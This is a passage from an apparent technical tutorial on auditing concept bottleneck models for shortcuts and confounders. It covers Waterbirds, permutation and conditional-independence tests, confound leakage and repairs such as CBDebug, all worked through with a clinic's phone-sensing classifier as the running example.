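The same researchers also retrained models on Waterbirds, a standard test for reliance on shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced the dataset, which shows birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains, 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test data, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A model that relies on the background will do badly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, shows this better than average accuracy does.

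Bénard and colleagues used the procedure and the list of 533 concepts from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025). They had each model select about ten concepts per category. They then sorted these by hand into bird concepts, such as "gull-like body", and background concepts, such as "harbor" and "tree", and retrained the models on each group.

| Model and concepts | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land (worst group) |
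|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, all selected | 99.6% | 58.0% | 89.3% | 34.9% |
| Hoeffding, bird only | 98.9% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 41.3% |
| Hoeffding, background only | 99.1% | 47.6% | 90.0% | 23.2% |
| Linear, all selected | 99.7% | 61.2% | 88.3% | 22.1% |
| Linear, bird only | 99.6% | 74.5% | 77.3% | 35.2% |
| Linear, background only | 99.6% | 50.1% | 86.9% | 14.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose when the models used only bird concepts and fell when they used only background concepts. This is good evidence that both original models relied partly on the background.

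Even with only the bird concepts, the Hoeffding CBM was 31 percentage points less accurate on landbirds over water than over land, and 41 points less accurate on waterbirds over land than over water. With all its selected concepts, the gaps were 42 and 54 points, so leaving out the background concepts closed only about a quarter of each. A vision-language model supplied the concept scores, and its score for "gull-like body" may well rise when there is sea in the picture. The sorting of concepts into bird and background was also debatable, since "lacelike", "matted" and "porous" all counted as background.

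Zeroing the background concepts without retraining gave stranger results. The Hoeffding CBM identified 97.7% of landbirds over water but only 36.1% of waterbirds over water, which suggests that it predicts "landbird" too often, like the model in the running example. The linear model reportedly got every bird on its usual background right and every bird on an unusual background wrong. A model that sorts perfectly by background would produce this pattern, though Bénard and colleagues interpret it as a model with no useful signal left. Sorting by background is hard to reconcile with having removed the background concepts, so the retrained figures seem safer to use.

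### Whether a concept matters only because of its missing values

A concept can also seem important because of how developers fill in its missing values. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) examined this in a model that uses 12 concepts, such as the length of a star's cycle, to sort 18,000 stars of changing brightness into six classes. In the main experiments, the concept values come directly from a space telescope's catalogue, so there is no learned g and the results concern only f.

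The concept R31 describes the shape of the brightness curve. Removing it and retraining lowered accuracy by 1.95 percentage points, more than removing any other concept did. But the catalogue had no values of R31 for three of the six classes, which made up half the stars, and the developers had filled the gaps with a constant for each class. The model might therefore have been using R31 only to recognise stars with missing data. The same was true of two related concepts.

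Yin replaced the constants for all three concepts with random draws from the stars that had real values. Accuracy fell from 94.29% to 93.20%, so the pattern of missing values had contributed about 1.1 points. Removing R31 then lowered accuracy by 2.17 points, which was not significantly different from the earlier drop, and Yin concludes that R31 carries real information about the stars.

That conclusion is reasonable, though the comparison used only five splits of the data, so it could have missed a modest change. The comparison also shows a weakness of removing one concept at a time. Before the randomisation, a model without R31 could still recognise missing data from the other two concepts, so removing R31 alone could not have revealed most of the 1.1 points.

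The ranking of the concepts also depended on the measure and the model. Yin compared five measures of importance, including the size of the weights, sensitivity to noise and how much removing a concept worsened the predictions. The typical agreement between two rankings was 0.44, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In another test, Yin added noise to every concept and then restored them one at a time. Restoring R31 helped most in the catalogue version, but restoring the star's colour helped most in a version that learned its concepts from the brightness curves.

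The clinic could run a similar test if it fills in missing step counts with a constant. It would replace the constants with random draws from days that have data, retrain, and compare the accuracies. Yin also suggests adding a yes/no concept for whether data is available. The clinic's "hours without data" already does something similar, but it can separate missing data from inactivity only if the filled-in step counts don't also reveal the gaps.

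## Confirming the finding with statistical tests and changed data

Weights, interventions and shuffled concepts all rely on the concept scores, so one faulty score can distort the results of all three methods. The auditor can check those results with tests that need only the classifier's predictions, the true labels and a separate record of the confounder. These tests also work on a classifier without a concept layer, including one the clinic bought.

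Suppose the auditor wants to check the two-concept model, which labels a day as "withdrawn" whenever the patient left the phone behind and is right on 80% of days.

### Simple baselines

The easiest test is to train a classifier on nuisance variables alone, taking their values from logs or a second sensor instead of the concept scores. A classifier that uses only phone-carrying again reaches 80% accuracy, the same as the model, so the model's accuracy doesn't require any information about walking.

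In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 hip x-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, reached 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve it. The scanner was also almost perfectly predictable from the x-rays, so the network could have used this information, but the score of the model without images doesn't prove that it did.

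Another baseline always predicts each person's usual label. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) used phone location to predict whether people were stressed or happy on a given day. Their data came from 15 students in one study and 31 members of a university community in another. They trained several standard models on each person's own data and compared the best with this baseline.

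| Prediction | Error of personal baseline | Error of best model |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, students | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Happiness, university community | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Stress, university community | 25.2% | 23.4% |

None of the models was significantly better than the baseline. DeMasi and colleagues recommend reporting each person's "user lift" (the baseline's error minus the model's error), because an average can hide people for whom the model does worse than the baseline. About 77% of the similar studies they reviewed made no comparison with a personal baseline. Few participants in this literature were patients, and people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the baseline easier to beat. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (2024) found similar results in seven mobile-health datasets, where a person's last answer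 or own average was the best simple predictor and sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models.

The personal baseline needs earlier labels from the same patient, so it is a fair comparison only if the clinic will also have those labels. In the earlier example, each patient was withdrawn on either 90% or 10% of days. The baseline would be right on 90% of days, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would have a user lift of −10 points.

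### Keeping each participant in one part of the data

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how having the same people in the training and test data can inflate accuracy. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the records are split at random, a classifier can learn to label 0.4 metres per second as healthy and get every test record right. If each person's records all go in either the training set or the test set, accuracy is roughly 50%, because walking speed doesn't separate the two groups well.

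They then used phone data from 30 people to recognise six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they split the records at random, the error was about 2% even with only two people in the data. When they split by participant, the error fell from 27% to between 7% and 9% as the number of people grew. Of 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearables, 28 split the data by record. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13% for the papers that split by participant.

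In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues measure how much a classifier gains from recognising people. They shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's records the same new label, and then split the records at random. The new labels have no connection with the disease, so a classifier can beat chance only by recognising people. With voice recordings from 22 people in mPower, a phone study of Parkinson's disease, the AUC after shuffling averaged about 0.95, as high as with the real diagnoses. With finger-tapping data, the real diagnoses gave a higher AUC than the shuffled ones, so the classifier had also learned something about the disease. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021) uses a similar shuffle and also trains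 classifiers to identify each child from movement data, which the classifiers did without error.

The clinic can't apply this shuffle directly, because its patients have both withdrawn and ordinary days. It can instead compare results from the two ways of splitting the data, as Little suggests in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). A large gap between the results may mean that the classifier recognises patients, but Little cautions that it could also mean the training data contain nobody similar to the people in the test. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues found some sign of this mismatch in mPower but argue that it can't explain the whole gap.

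Participant-wise splits don't protect against other confounders. In Little's example, all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, so a classifier can succeed by detecting age, even on new people. The phone shortcut also works on new patients if they have the same habits, and the two-concept model would still be right on 80% of their days.

### Shuffling labels within levels of the confounder

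*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) uses restricted permutation to test for a particular confounder. The steps for phone-carrying are as follows.

1. Split the data into training and test sets.
2. In each set, shuffle the labels among the days with the phone, and separately among the days without it.
3. Train the classifier on the shuffled labels, test it on the shuffled labels and record its accuracy.
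4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the accuracy on the real labels.

The shuffle preserves the link between carrying and the label but removes any other link between the sensor data and the label. In the running example, 150 of the 600 days with the phone and 350 of the 400 days without it are still labeled withdrawn after the shuffle. A classifier that labels a day withdrawn when the patient left the phone behind is therefore still right on 450 + 350 = 800 of the 1,000 days. Accuracy stays at 80%, so none of the original accuracy came from walking. AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 because walking does affect the model's probabilities.

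In Chaibub Neto's simulations, the shuffled results centred on an AUC of 0.5 when there was no confounding. In one simulation with confounding, they centred near 0.9 and the real AUC was about 0.98, so the classifier had learned the disease as well as the confounder. In another, the real AUC of about 0.75 was well within the range of the shuffled results, so there was no sign that the classifier had learned the disease.

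The auditor has to divide a continuous confounder, such as hours without data, into bands before the shuffle. If the bands are too wide, the shuffle also breaks part of the confounder's link with the label, and the auditor will underestimate the confounding.

### Why the shuffle misstates the confounder's share

It is tempting to read the shuffled accuracy as the part that the confounder contributes, and Chaibub Neto originally proposed this. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, show that it is generally wrong. Let X be a feature of the sensor data, Y the label, Y* the shuffled label and D the confounder. Their theorem gives the average covariance after the shuffle:

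E[Cov(X, Y*)] = Cov(X, Y) − Cov(X, Y | D) = Cov(X, D) Cov(Y, D) / Var(D).

Here Cov(X, Y | D) is the partial covariance, the part left after removing what D explains linearly. The result follows because, within each level of D, the shuffled labels are on average unrelated to X, so their partial covariance with X is zero. Only the part that D explains remains, and the shuffle doesn't change Cov(Y, D).

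The difficulty is that X can be related to D for two reasons. The confounder may affect the feature directly, or the label may affect the feature and also be related to the confounder. Suppose all three variables are scaled to have a variance of 1 and their relations are linear. Let u be the link between confounder and label, v the direct effect of the confounder on the feature, and w the effect of the label on the feature. Then

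Cov(X, Y) = w + uv,

and the confounder's part is uv. But Cov(X, D) = v + uw, so the shuffle gives

u(v + uw) = uv + u²w.

The method measures the confounder's share correctly only when the extra term u²w is zero. This happens only if the label has no effect on the feature, so the behaviour contributes nothing, or if the confounder is unrelated to the label, so there is no confounding to measure.

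The running example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a classifier uses only true walking, measured by a watch. Carrying the phone has no direct effect on this measurement, so the confounder's share should be zero. But u² is 0.375, so the shuffle attributes 37.5% of the covariance between walking and withdrawal to the phone. The classifier's accuracy falls from 65% to about 56% after the shuffle, rather than to 50%. An auditor might wrongly conclude that about 6 of its 15 points above chance came from the phone.

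The result for the two-concept model still holds because its accuracy didn't fall. When accuracy falls partway to chance, the auditor shouldn't use the shuffle to estimate how much of the accuracy comes from each source.

### Tests of conditional independence

As an alternative, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues test how the prediction, the label and the confounder are related. Some tests hold one variable fixed, for example by comparing only days with the same label. If the assumed causal relations are right and no effects cancel out, the five results should form one of these patterns.

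| Relation | Confounded | Only the confounder | Adjusted by cleaning the features | Adjusted by matching or weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and label | Related | Related | Related | Related |
| Prediction and confounder | Related | Related | Related | Related |
| Confounder and label | Related | Related | Related | Unrelated |
| Prediction and label, confounder fixed | Related | Unrelated | Related | Related |
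| Prediction and confounder, label fixed | Related | Related | Unrelated | Related |

The two-concept model's yes/no output fits the "only the confounder" pattern because it is the same on every day with the phone, whatever the label. Its probabilities fit the "confounded" pattern because they also depend on walking. The classifier that uses only the watch fits the pattern for cleaned features, so these tests do not produce the false alarm that the shuffle did.

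With yes/no variables, the last test in the table just compares percentages. The two-concept model flags 0% of ordinary days with the phone and 100% of ordinary days without it.

This test can also raise a false alarm. If patients usually take the phone when they go for a walk, even a perfect measure of walking will be related to phone carrying among days with the same label. The clinic would then need to compare days with the same label and the same true amount of walking.

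### The effect of age in mPower

Chaibub Neto and colleagues used these tests on motion-sensor data from 796 people with Parkinson's disease and 3,148 without it. Age was the suspected confounder because it affects how people walk and is related to the disease. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 30 different splits of the data. Without adjustment, all five relations were present, which is the "confounded" pattern.

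Matching people by age removed the relation between age and diagnosis and left the other four relations in place, as expected from the table. However, matching discards everyone without a suitable match.

The researchers tried to balance the ages by sampling some people more often than others, but this weighting only partly removed the link between age and diagnosis. A rank correlation, which detects relations that consistently rise or fall, found no link in a few of the splits. A test that also detects more complicated relations still found a link in every split.

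Residualising fits a straight line that predicts each feature from age and keeps only the difference between the feature and the line. It failed, since all five relations remained and the AUC was even higher than without adjustment. The four features that had mattered least to the classifier now mattered most, and they also had the strongest non-linear relations with age. The worst of these was a yes/no feature. Subtracting a line that varies with age from a value of 0 or 1 leaves a number that differs by age, which a decision tree can use to tell people's ages apart.

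The same thing would happen to the clinic's yes/no score for "phone recorded a 30-minute walk". Its average is 0.625 on days with the phone and 0 on days without it. After the auditor subtracts these averages, days with the phone have a value of 0.375 or −0.625, and days without it have exactly 0. The score's correlation with carrying the phone is zero, but a decision tree can use the exact 0 to identify every day without the phone. Accuracy rises from 75.5% to 80%.

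Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, show that this is a general risk with non-linear models. They used the label itself as an extreme confounder and residualised the features of ten public datasets. The accuracy of random forests rose instead of falling on seven of them. In a bank's customer data, the residualised features typically had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals, yet a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. To check for leakage, they shuffle the features before residualising them. Shuffled features contain no information about the label, so an AUC well above 0.5 means that the adjustment has put the confounder into them. The check missed the problem in one of their simulations, so an AUC near 0.5 does not rule out leakage.

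### Testing without retraining

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, criticises both approaches. He argues that the permutation method can produce too many false alarms and requires retraining the model. He also shows that when the data are slightly non-normal or non-linear, partial rank correlations, which the mPower analysis used, can find relations that don't exist. This second problem matters little for the finding on matching, which depends on the simple relation between age and diagnosis. It could matter for the finding on residualising, but the change in the features' importance is separate evidence that residualising failed.

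His partial confounder test checks whether the prediction is related to the confounder among cases with the same label. It models how the confounder depends on the label, then repeatedly reorders the confounder's values in a way that preserves this dependence. If the real values predict the model's output better than nearly all the reordered ones, the model is biased. The full confounder test checks whether the prediction is still related to the label when the confounder is held fixed. As *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) explains, a small p-value is a bad result in the partial test, because it indicates bias, but a good one in the full test, because it indicates that the confounder isn't the only thing driving the model.

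Spisak cites a theorem that no test of this kind can both control false alarms and detect real relations without some assumption about the data. His test assumes a model of how the confounder depends on the label, but makes almost no assumptions about the predictions. In simulations with 1,000 cases, it detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variation to be detected 75% to 98% of the time. These figures assume independent cases. A thousand days of data from 20 patients contain much less information than data from a thousand patients, and an auditor who ignores this will get p-values that are too small.

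Spisak tested models that predicted intelligence or autism from brain scans. Before adjustment, all four confounders he examined, including age and head movement, biased the models. Residualising passed the test for all four, which fits the findings of Hamdan and colleagues, because these models were linear. A second method passed for three but left a bias from the imaging centre.

A model trained on matched data may still fail the partial test, meaning that its prediction remains related to the confounder even when the label is held fixed (last column of the table). For example, matching stops a classifier from learning that age predicts Parkinson's disease, but older people still walk more slowly, so the classifier may give them more false alarms.

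### Data in which the link is broken

The most direct test is to run the classifier on data in which the confounder no longer predicts the label. If patients carry the phone equally often on withdrawn and ordinary days, the two-concept model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, while a classifier that uses only true walking stays at 65%. If the link is reversed, so that patients carry the phone on 90% of withdrawn days and 30% of ordinary ones, the two-concept model's accuracy falls to 20%.

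The clinic can create such a test set by selecting days from its existing data. From each label, it could keep 150 days with the phone and 50 without it, for a total of 400 of the original 1,000 days. The rarest combinations, ordinary days without the phone and withdrawn days with it, limit the size of the set.

Badgeley and colleagues did this for their hip-fracture network by choosing x-rays without fractures that resembled those with fractures in other respects. Matching on age and sex hardly changed the AUC, from 0.78 to 0.76. Matching on all the patient variables, including recent falls and pain, reduced it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables reduced it to 0.52, no better than guessing. They repeated the test on another group's fracture detector, which had an AUC of 0.99 before and after matching. That dataset had fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that matching doesn't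 automatically lower a model's AUC.

TravelingBirds, the dataset in which Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, is a harsher test because the new backgrounds mislead a model that relies on them. Task error was 0.627 for the standard model, 0.482 for the joint and independent bottlenecks, and 0.496 for the sequential one, so the bottlenecks' advantage didn't depend on joint training.

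Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to concepts that species with different backgrounds share. But they warn that it depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and test, and that an arbitrary list shouldn't be expected to help. In the clinic's data, phone-carrying has a correlation of 0.61 in absolute value with the label but only 0.18 with true walking, so a bottleneck trained on watch labels and given a watch signal should be more robust. A bottleneck built on the concept "phone recorded a 30-minute walk" has no such advantage, because that concept's correlation with phone-carrying is 0.63.

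### Collecting such data in a sensing study

Selecting from existing data can balance only the variables that were recorded. Before the study starts, the clinic could instead randomly assign the days when a patient carries a study phone on a belt and the days when the phone stays at home. The patient's mood can't influence the assignment, but it can influence whether the patient follows it. The auditor should therefore use the watch to check that patients carried the phone at similar rates on withdrawn and ordinary days. Patients should keep their own phones with them, since it might be unsafe for a withdrawn person to go out without one.

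The clinic can avoid comparing different days by using two identical study phones, one on the patient's belt and one on a desk. Both phones then cover the same day, with the same walks and the same label. The two-concept model would classify every record from the desk phone as withdrawn and every record from the belt phone as ordinary. This tests only the motion data, because nobody makes calls or reads messages on a study phone.

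An easier version is to replace a day's motion data with a recording from a phone lying still. If the prediction changes to "withdrawn", the classifier is responding to the motionless phone. The reverse replacement isn't possible, because software can't recover a walk that the phone didn't record.

For the other rivals, the clinic could give everyone the same phone model, send questionnaires at random times and recruit all participants in the same way. About 100 days on which carrying the phone is randomised would be enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 50% if the days were independent. Days from the same patient tend to be alike, so it would be better to collect more days and spread them over many patients.

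### When the tests and the concept layer disagree

If the concept layer shows little dependence on "phone carried" but accuracy collapses when the link is broken, and nothing else about the data changed, the auditor should trust the accuracy result. They should then look for another way that carrying the phone affects the prediction. The most likely are leakage, a confounded proxy concept and a missing concept. For example, a bottleneck whose only concept is "walked at least 30 minutes", scored from the phone's steps, appears to depend entirely on walking. But it flags 30% of ordinary days when the phone was carried and all ordinary days when it wasn't.

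The results can also conflict in the other direction, when the model puts a large weight on "phone carried" but its accuracy holds up after the link is broken. The auditor should first check that the new data did break the link. If they did, the "phone carried" score may partly measure inactivity, or a second phone concept may have a weight that cancels the first. If the bottleneck model imitates the clinic's classifier, it may depend on the phone even though the classifier doesn't.

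If the nuisance-only baseline is high but no other test shows a problem, the data contained a shortcut that the classifier doesn't seem to have used. The clinic should still repeat the tests whenever it retrains the classifier, because the next version could learn the shortcut from the same data.

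## Removing the confounded concept and retraining

Suppose the audit finds that the clinic's two-concept model depends on "phone carried". The clinic can delete that concept, but it then has to retrain the model on walking alone, because without retraining the model classifies every day as withdrawn. The repaired model's accuracy depends on where the walking score comes from. The table compares accuracy in the study with accuracy in a population where patients carry the phone on 60% of days, whether or not they are withdrawn.

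| Model | In the study | Where carrying is unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 80% | 50% |
| "Phone carried" deleted, no retraining | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained on true walking | 65% | 65% |
| Retrained on "phone recorded a 30-minute walk" | 75.5% | 59% |

A developer who compared the repairs only on the study data would choose the last one, which is worse in the other population. The small drop from 80% to 75.5% should make the auditor suspicious. If the model depended on the phone, removing that information should lower accuracy more, unless some of it still reaches the prediction another way. The repair therefore also tests the diagnosis, as long as the clinic measures accuracy where the link is broken too.

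### Weighting the days

Carrying is still associated with the label if the model is retrained on the same data, so the model can relearn the association through any score that reflects carrying. One remedy is to give some days more weight in training, so that carrying no longer predicts the label. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) describes how to calculate such weights with an ordinary classifier. The method was developed to estimate the effects of treatments that were not assigned at random. The clinic could use it as follows.

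1. List the label and the carrying value for every day, then make a copy of the list with the labels shuffled.
2. Train a classifier to tell the shuffled rows from the real ones. Call its estimated probability that a row is shuffled η.
3. Give each real day the weight u = η/(1 − η).

Because the two lists are the same length, u equals p(d)p(y)/p(d, y) by Bayes' rule, where d is the carrying value and y is the label. This ratio is how common a combination of d and y would be if they were independent, divided by how common it is in the data.

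| Kind of day | Real days | Expected after shuffling | η | Weight u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not withdrawn, phone carried | 450 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Not withdrawn, phone left behind | 50 | 200 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Withdrawn, phone carried | 150 | 300 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Withdrawn, phone left behind | 350 | 200 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

After weighting, patients carry the phone on 60% of each kind of day. If the clinic retrains f on the true values of walking and carrying in the weighted data, "phone carried" gets a weight of zero and walking keeps its weight of −1.25.

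A single shuffle breaks the association only approximately, so Arbour and colleagues average the weights over several shuffles. The method also requires every combination to occur in the data. If patients never left the phone behind on ordinary days, no weight could make up for the missing days. Even in the running example, 50 days are weighted to count as 200, and by a standard formula the 1,000 weighted days are equivalent to only about 583 equally weighted ones.

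Weighting doesn't repair a faulty concept score. If the only concept is "phone recorded a 30-minute walk", weighting reduces the absolute value of its weight from 2.52 to 0.83, but the model gives the same yes/no answers as before, labeling a day withdrawn whenever the phone recorded no walk.

In this case it is better to keep "phone carried" in the bottleneck. Trained on the weighted days with both concepts, f becomes

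log-odds of "withdrawn" = 0.69 D − 1.25 R,

where D is carrying and R is the phone-recorded walk. The weight on R now equals the weight on true walking. On days without the phone, both terms are zero and the model gives a probability of 50%, which is reasonable because it has no information about walking on those days. Its accuracy where carrying is unrelated to the label is still 59%, but it no longer treats a missing phone as evidence of withdrawal. An auditor who insisted on a zero weight for every nuisance concept would reject this model and might accept the worse one.

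### CBDebug

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* combines removal with permutation weighting in a method called CBDebug. CBDebug works on models that get their concepts from data or from a vision-language model, where nobody has labelled the confounder.

1. People look through the concepts the model uses and mark those it shouldn't rely on, such as "beach" for identifying birds.
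2. The software removes these concepts from the bottleneck but keeps their scores for every training picture, as a substitute for confounder labels.
3. Permutation weighting uses the scores to calculate a weight for each picture. A waterbird on grass gets a high weight and a waterbird on a beach a low one.
4. The software alters some of the pictures, mostly ones with low weights, by mixing in an image of a removed concept. It might blend some bamboo into a picture of a waterbird at sea, for example, and keep the label "waterbird".
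5. The model trains again on the weighted and altered pictures.

In step 4, the software uses each picture's weight to set the probability of altering that picture. It subtracts each weight from the largest weight, rescales the differences to run from 0 to 1, and raises them to a power γ (2 in most of the tests).

The scores in step 2 are only as accurate as the concept predictor. For one participant's choices on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching backgrounds, CBDebug's weights averaged 7.1 for waterbirds over land and 0.6 for waterbirds over water. Weights based on the true backgrounds would have been about 14.7 and 0.27, judging by the number of pictures in each group. With CBDebug's weights, about 39% of the weighted waterbirds are over land, compared with 88% of the landbirds, so the background still predicts the label, though less strongly than before. The clinic should use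 its watch-based labels for carrying instead of the model's scores.

The clinic could also adapt step 4 by replacing the phone's motion data with a recording of a still phone on 300 of the 450 ordinary days when patients carried the phone. Patients would then appear not to be carrying the phone on 70% of both ordinary and withdrawn days. On the altered days, the model would have to get the walking score from the watch's data.

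### The trial with six users

Six computer science graduate students each marked concepts for two models on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. One model, PIP-Net, uses recurring image patches as concepts, and the other, a post-hoc CBM, uses concepts named in words. In MetaShift, a model has to distinguish cats from dogs and can be misled by whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three training runs for the original models and over the six sessions for the rest.

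| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Weighting without altered pictures | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
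| Altered pictures without weighting | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

CBDebug beat the original model in all four columns. For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, nearly all the gain came from weighting. The difference between 51.9% and 55.6% is far too small relative to the variation between sessions to show whether altering the pictures did any harm. The researchers warn that results for the post-hoc CBM depend heavily on the training run. A clinic that repaired its model once could easily get a result well above or below the average.

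Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt the post-hoc CBM. The researchers suggest that the post-hoc CBM did worse because it had fewer concepts left to rely on, since it used roughly 10 to 30 and PIP-Net used 100 to 200. Another likely reason is that the constant in its label predictor no longer suited the remaining concepts, as in the running example. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds after removal also varied widely between sessions (61.2 ± 18.8), as one would expect if some edited models gave nearly every bird the same label.

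The original post-hoc CBM relied on "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After participants removed such concepts, plain retraining produced a model that used "sea" and "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. The first inspection had missed these replacements because participants saw only the concepts the model was using, not the full list. Similarly, on MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The clinic should therefore expect a retrained model to replace "phone carried" with something like "hours without data", and should repeat the whole audit after each repair.

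After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each kind of bird all described birds. This is encouraging, but the post-hoc CBM's concept scores stayed frozen, so any background information already in the score for "duck-like body" remained. Some of the new concepts are also odd. In a test on celebrity photographs, the five most important concepts for dark hair after CBDebug included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

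### Correcting the concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove the confounder from the concept labels before training. They replace each concept label c with E[c | y], its average among examples with the same label y. They then train g to predict these averages and f to predict y from g's scores.

The method is meant for confounders that affect both the input and the concept labels. In one bird photograph, reflected light made a cormorant look green, and the annotator recorded a green back. The average green-back label for its species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corrected model predicted 0.11. Across 200 bird species, the model's top five predictions included the right species for 49.3% of photographs with the method, up from 39.5% without it. Bahadori and Heckerman also removed the concepts that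 each model ranked as least important and retrained the label predictor. The corrected model's accuracy held up better relative to its starting point, which suggests that its ranking was more reliable.

Averaging removes the confounder only if the confounder is unrelated to the label, an assumption Bahadori and Heckerman state. Reflected light might satisfy it, but phone-carrying doesn't. In the running example, the new label for "walked" would be 0.7 on every ordinary day and 0.4 on every withdrawn day, whether or not the patient walked. A model trained on this label would therefore be predicting withdrawal, and phone-carrying is the best clue to that. Even with watch data in the input, a day with a walk but no phone would get a walking score of about 0.46, while a day with the phone but no walk would get 0.58.

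With only two labels, every concept becomes a rescaled copy of the label. Having 200 species allows more variety, but the method still deliberately gives every bird of a species the same attributes. Saralajew and colleagues criticise this practice because it lets models infer attributes from the species, and it may account for part of the gain in accuracy. In the clinic, the method would suit only errors unrelated to withdrawal, such as those from a batch of faulty watches handed out at random.

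### Editing a model without retraining it

Retraining a large model can take hours. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate what retraining would produce and change the model's parameters directly. They use influence functions, which calculate how the best parameters would shift after a small change in the training data. For example, if someone corrects some concept labels, the new parameters of g are approximately

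new parameters = old parameters − H⁻¹ × (gradient with corrected labels − gradient with old labels),

where the gradients measure how the loss on those labels changes with the parameters, and the matrix H describes how the gradient of the whole loss changes. A second step updates f, because its inputs have changed. The same approach can delete concepts or training examples.

On knee x-rays, deleting one concept took 2.4 minutes and gave an F1 score of 0.840, compared with 259 minutes and 0.845 for retraining. On birds, deleting ten concepts took 0.6 minutes and gave an F1 score of 0.779, compared with 87 minutes and 0.781 for retraining. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to adding new data. It also found that the gap to full retraining did not widen over ten consecutive rounds of edits.

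These experiments measure how closely an edit matches retraining. Hu and colleagues chose the deleted concepts at random for the main comparison, so the results don't show whether the method can remove a confounder. Even a perfect edit would only reproduce plain retraining on the same data, which did little to improve worst-group accuracy in the CBDebug trial. The approximation may also be poor when one concept dominates a small model, because deleting it is a large change. A clinic whose model has seven concepts can retrain it instead. Editing might be useful for a larger model when new watch readings correct old labels, or when the clinic collects data from days on which it assigned phone-carrying at random.

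### Who decides that a concept is illegitimate

For each of these repairs, someone has to decide which concepts the model shouldn't use. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 used a causal definition. The others used one or more of four standards, which could lead to different decisions about the clinic's phone concept.

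| Standard | Papers | What it might imply for "phone carried" |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation should hold for new data | 126 | Keep it while patients' habits stay the same |
| It should be relevant to the task | 104 | Remove it if the task is to measure activity |
| It should do no harm | 80 | Remove it if false alarms lead to unwanted calls or visits |
| A person would use it | 53 | Keep it, since a relative might well notice a phone left at home |

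Bell and Wang argue that such judgments depend on what developers intend and expect, and are seldom a property of the data.

People may also disagree about concepts. In the CBDebug trial, two students marked the concepts in each trained model. Their average agreement on PIP-Net's image patches was 97.9% for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on the post-hoc CBM's verbal concepts it was 51.4% and 44.8%. If these figures count the concepts on which both students made the same choice, the last two are about what coin tosses would give. Someone who sees only the word "porous" can hardly tell whether it describes a feather or a rock. The clinic should therefore show its judges example days as well as concept names, and have at least two people mark the list independently.

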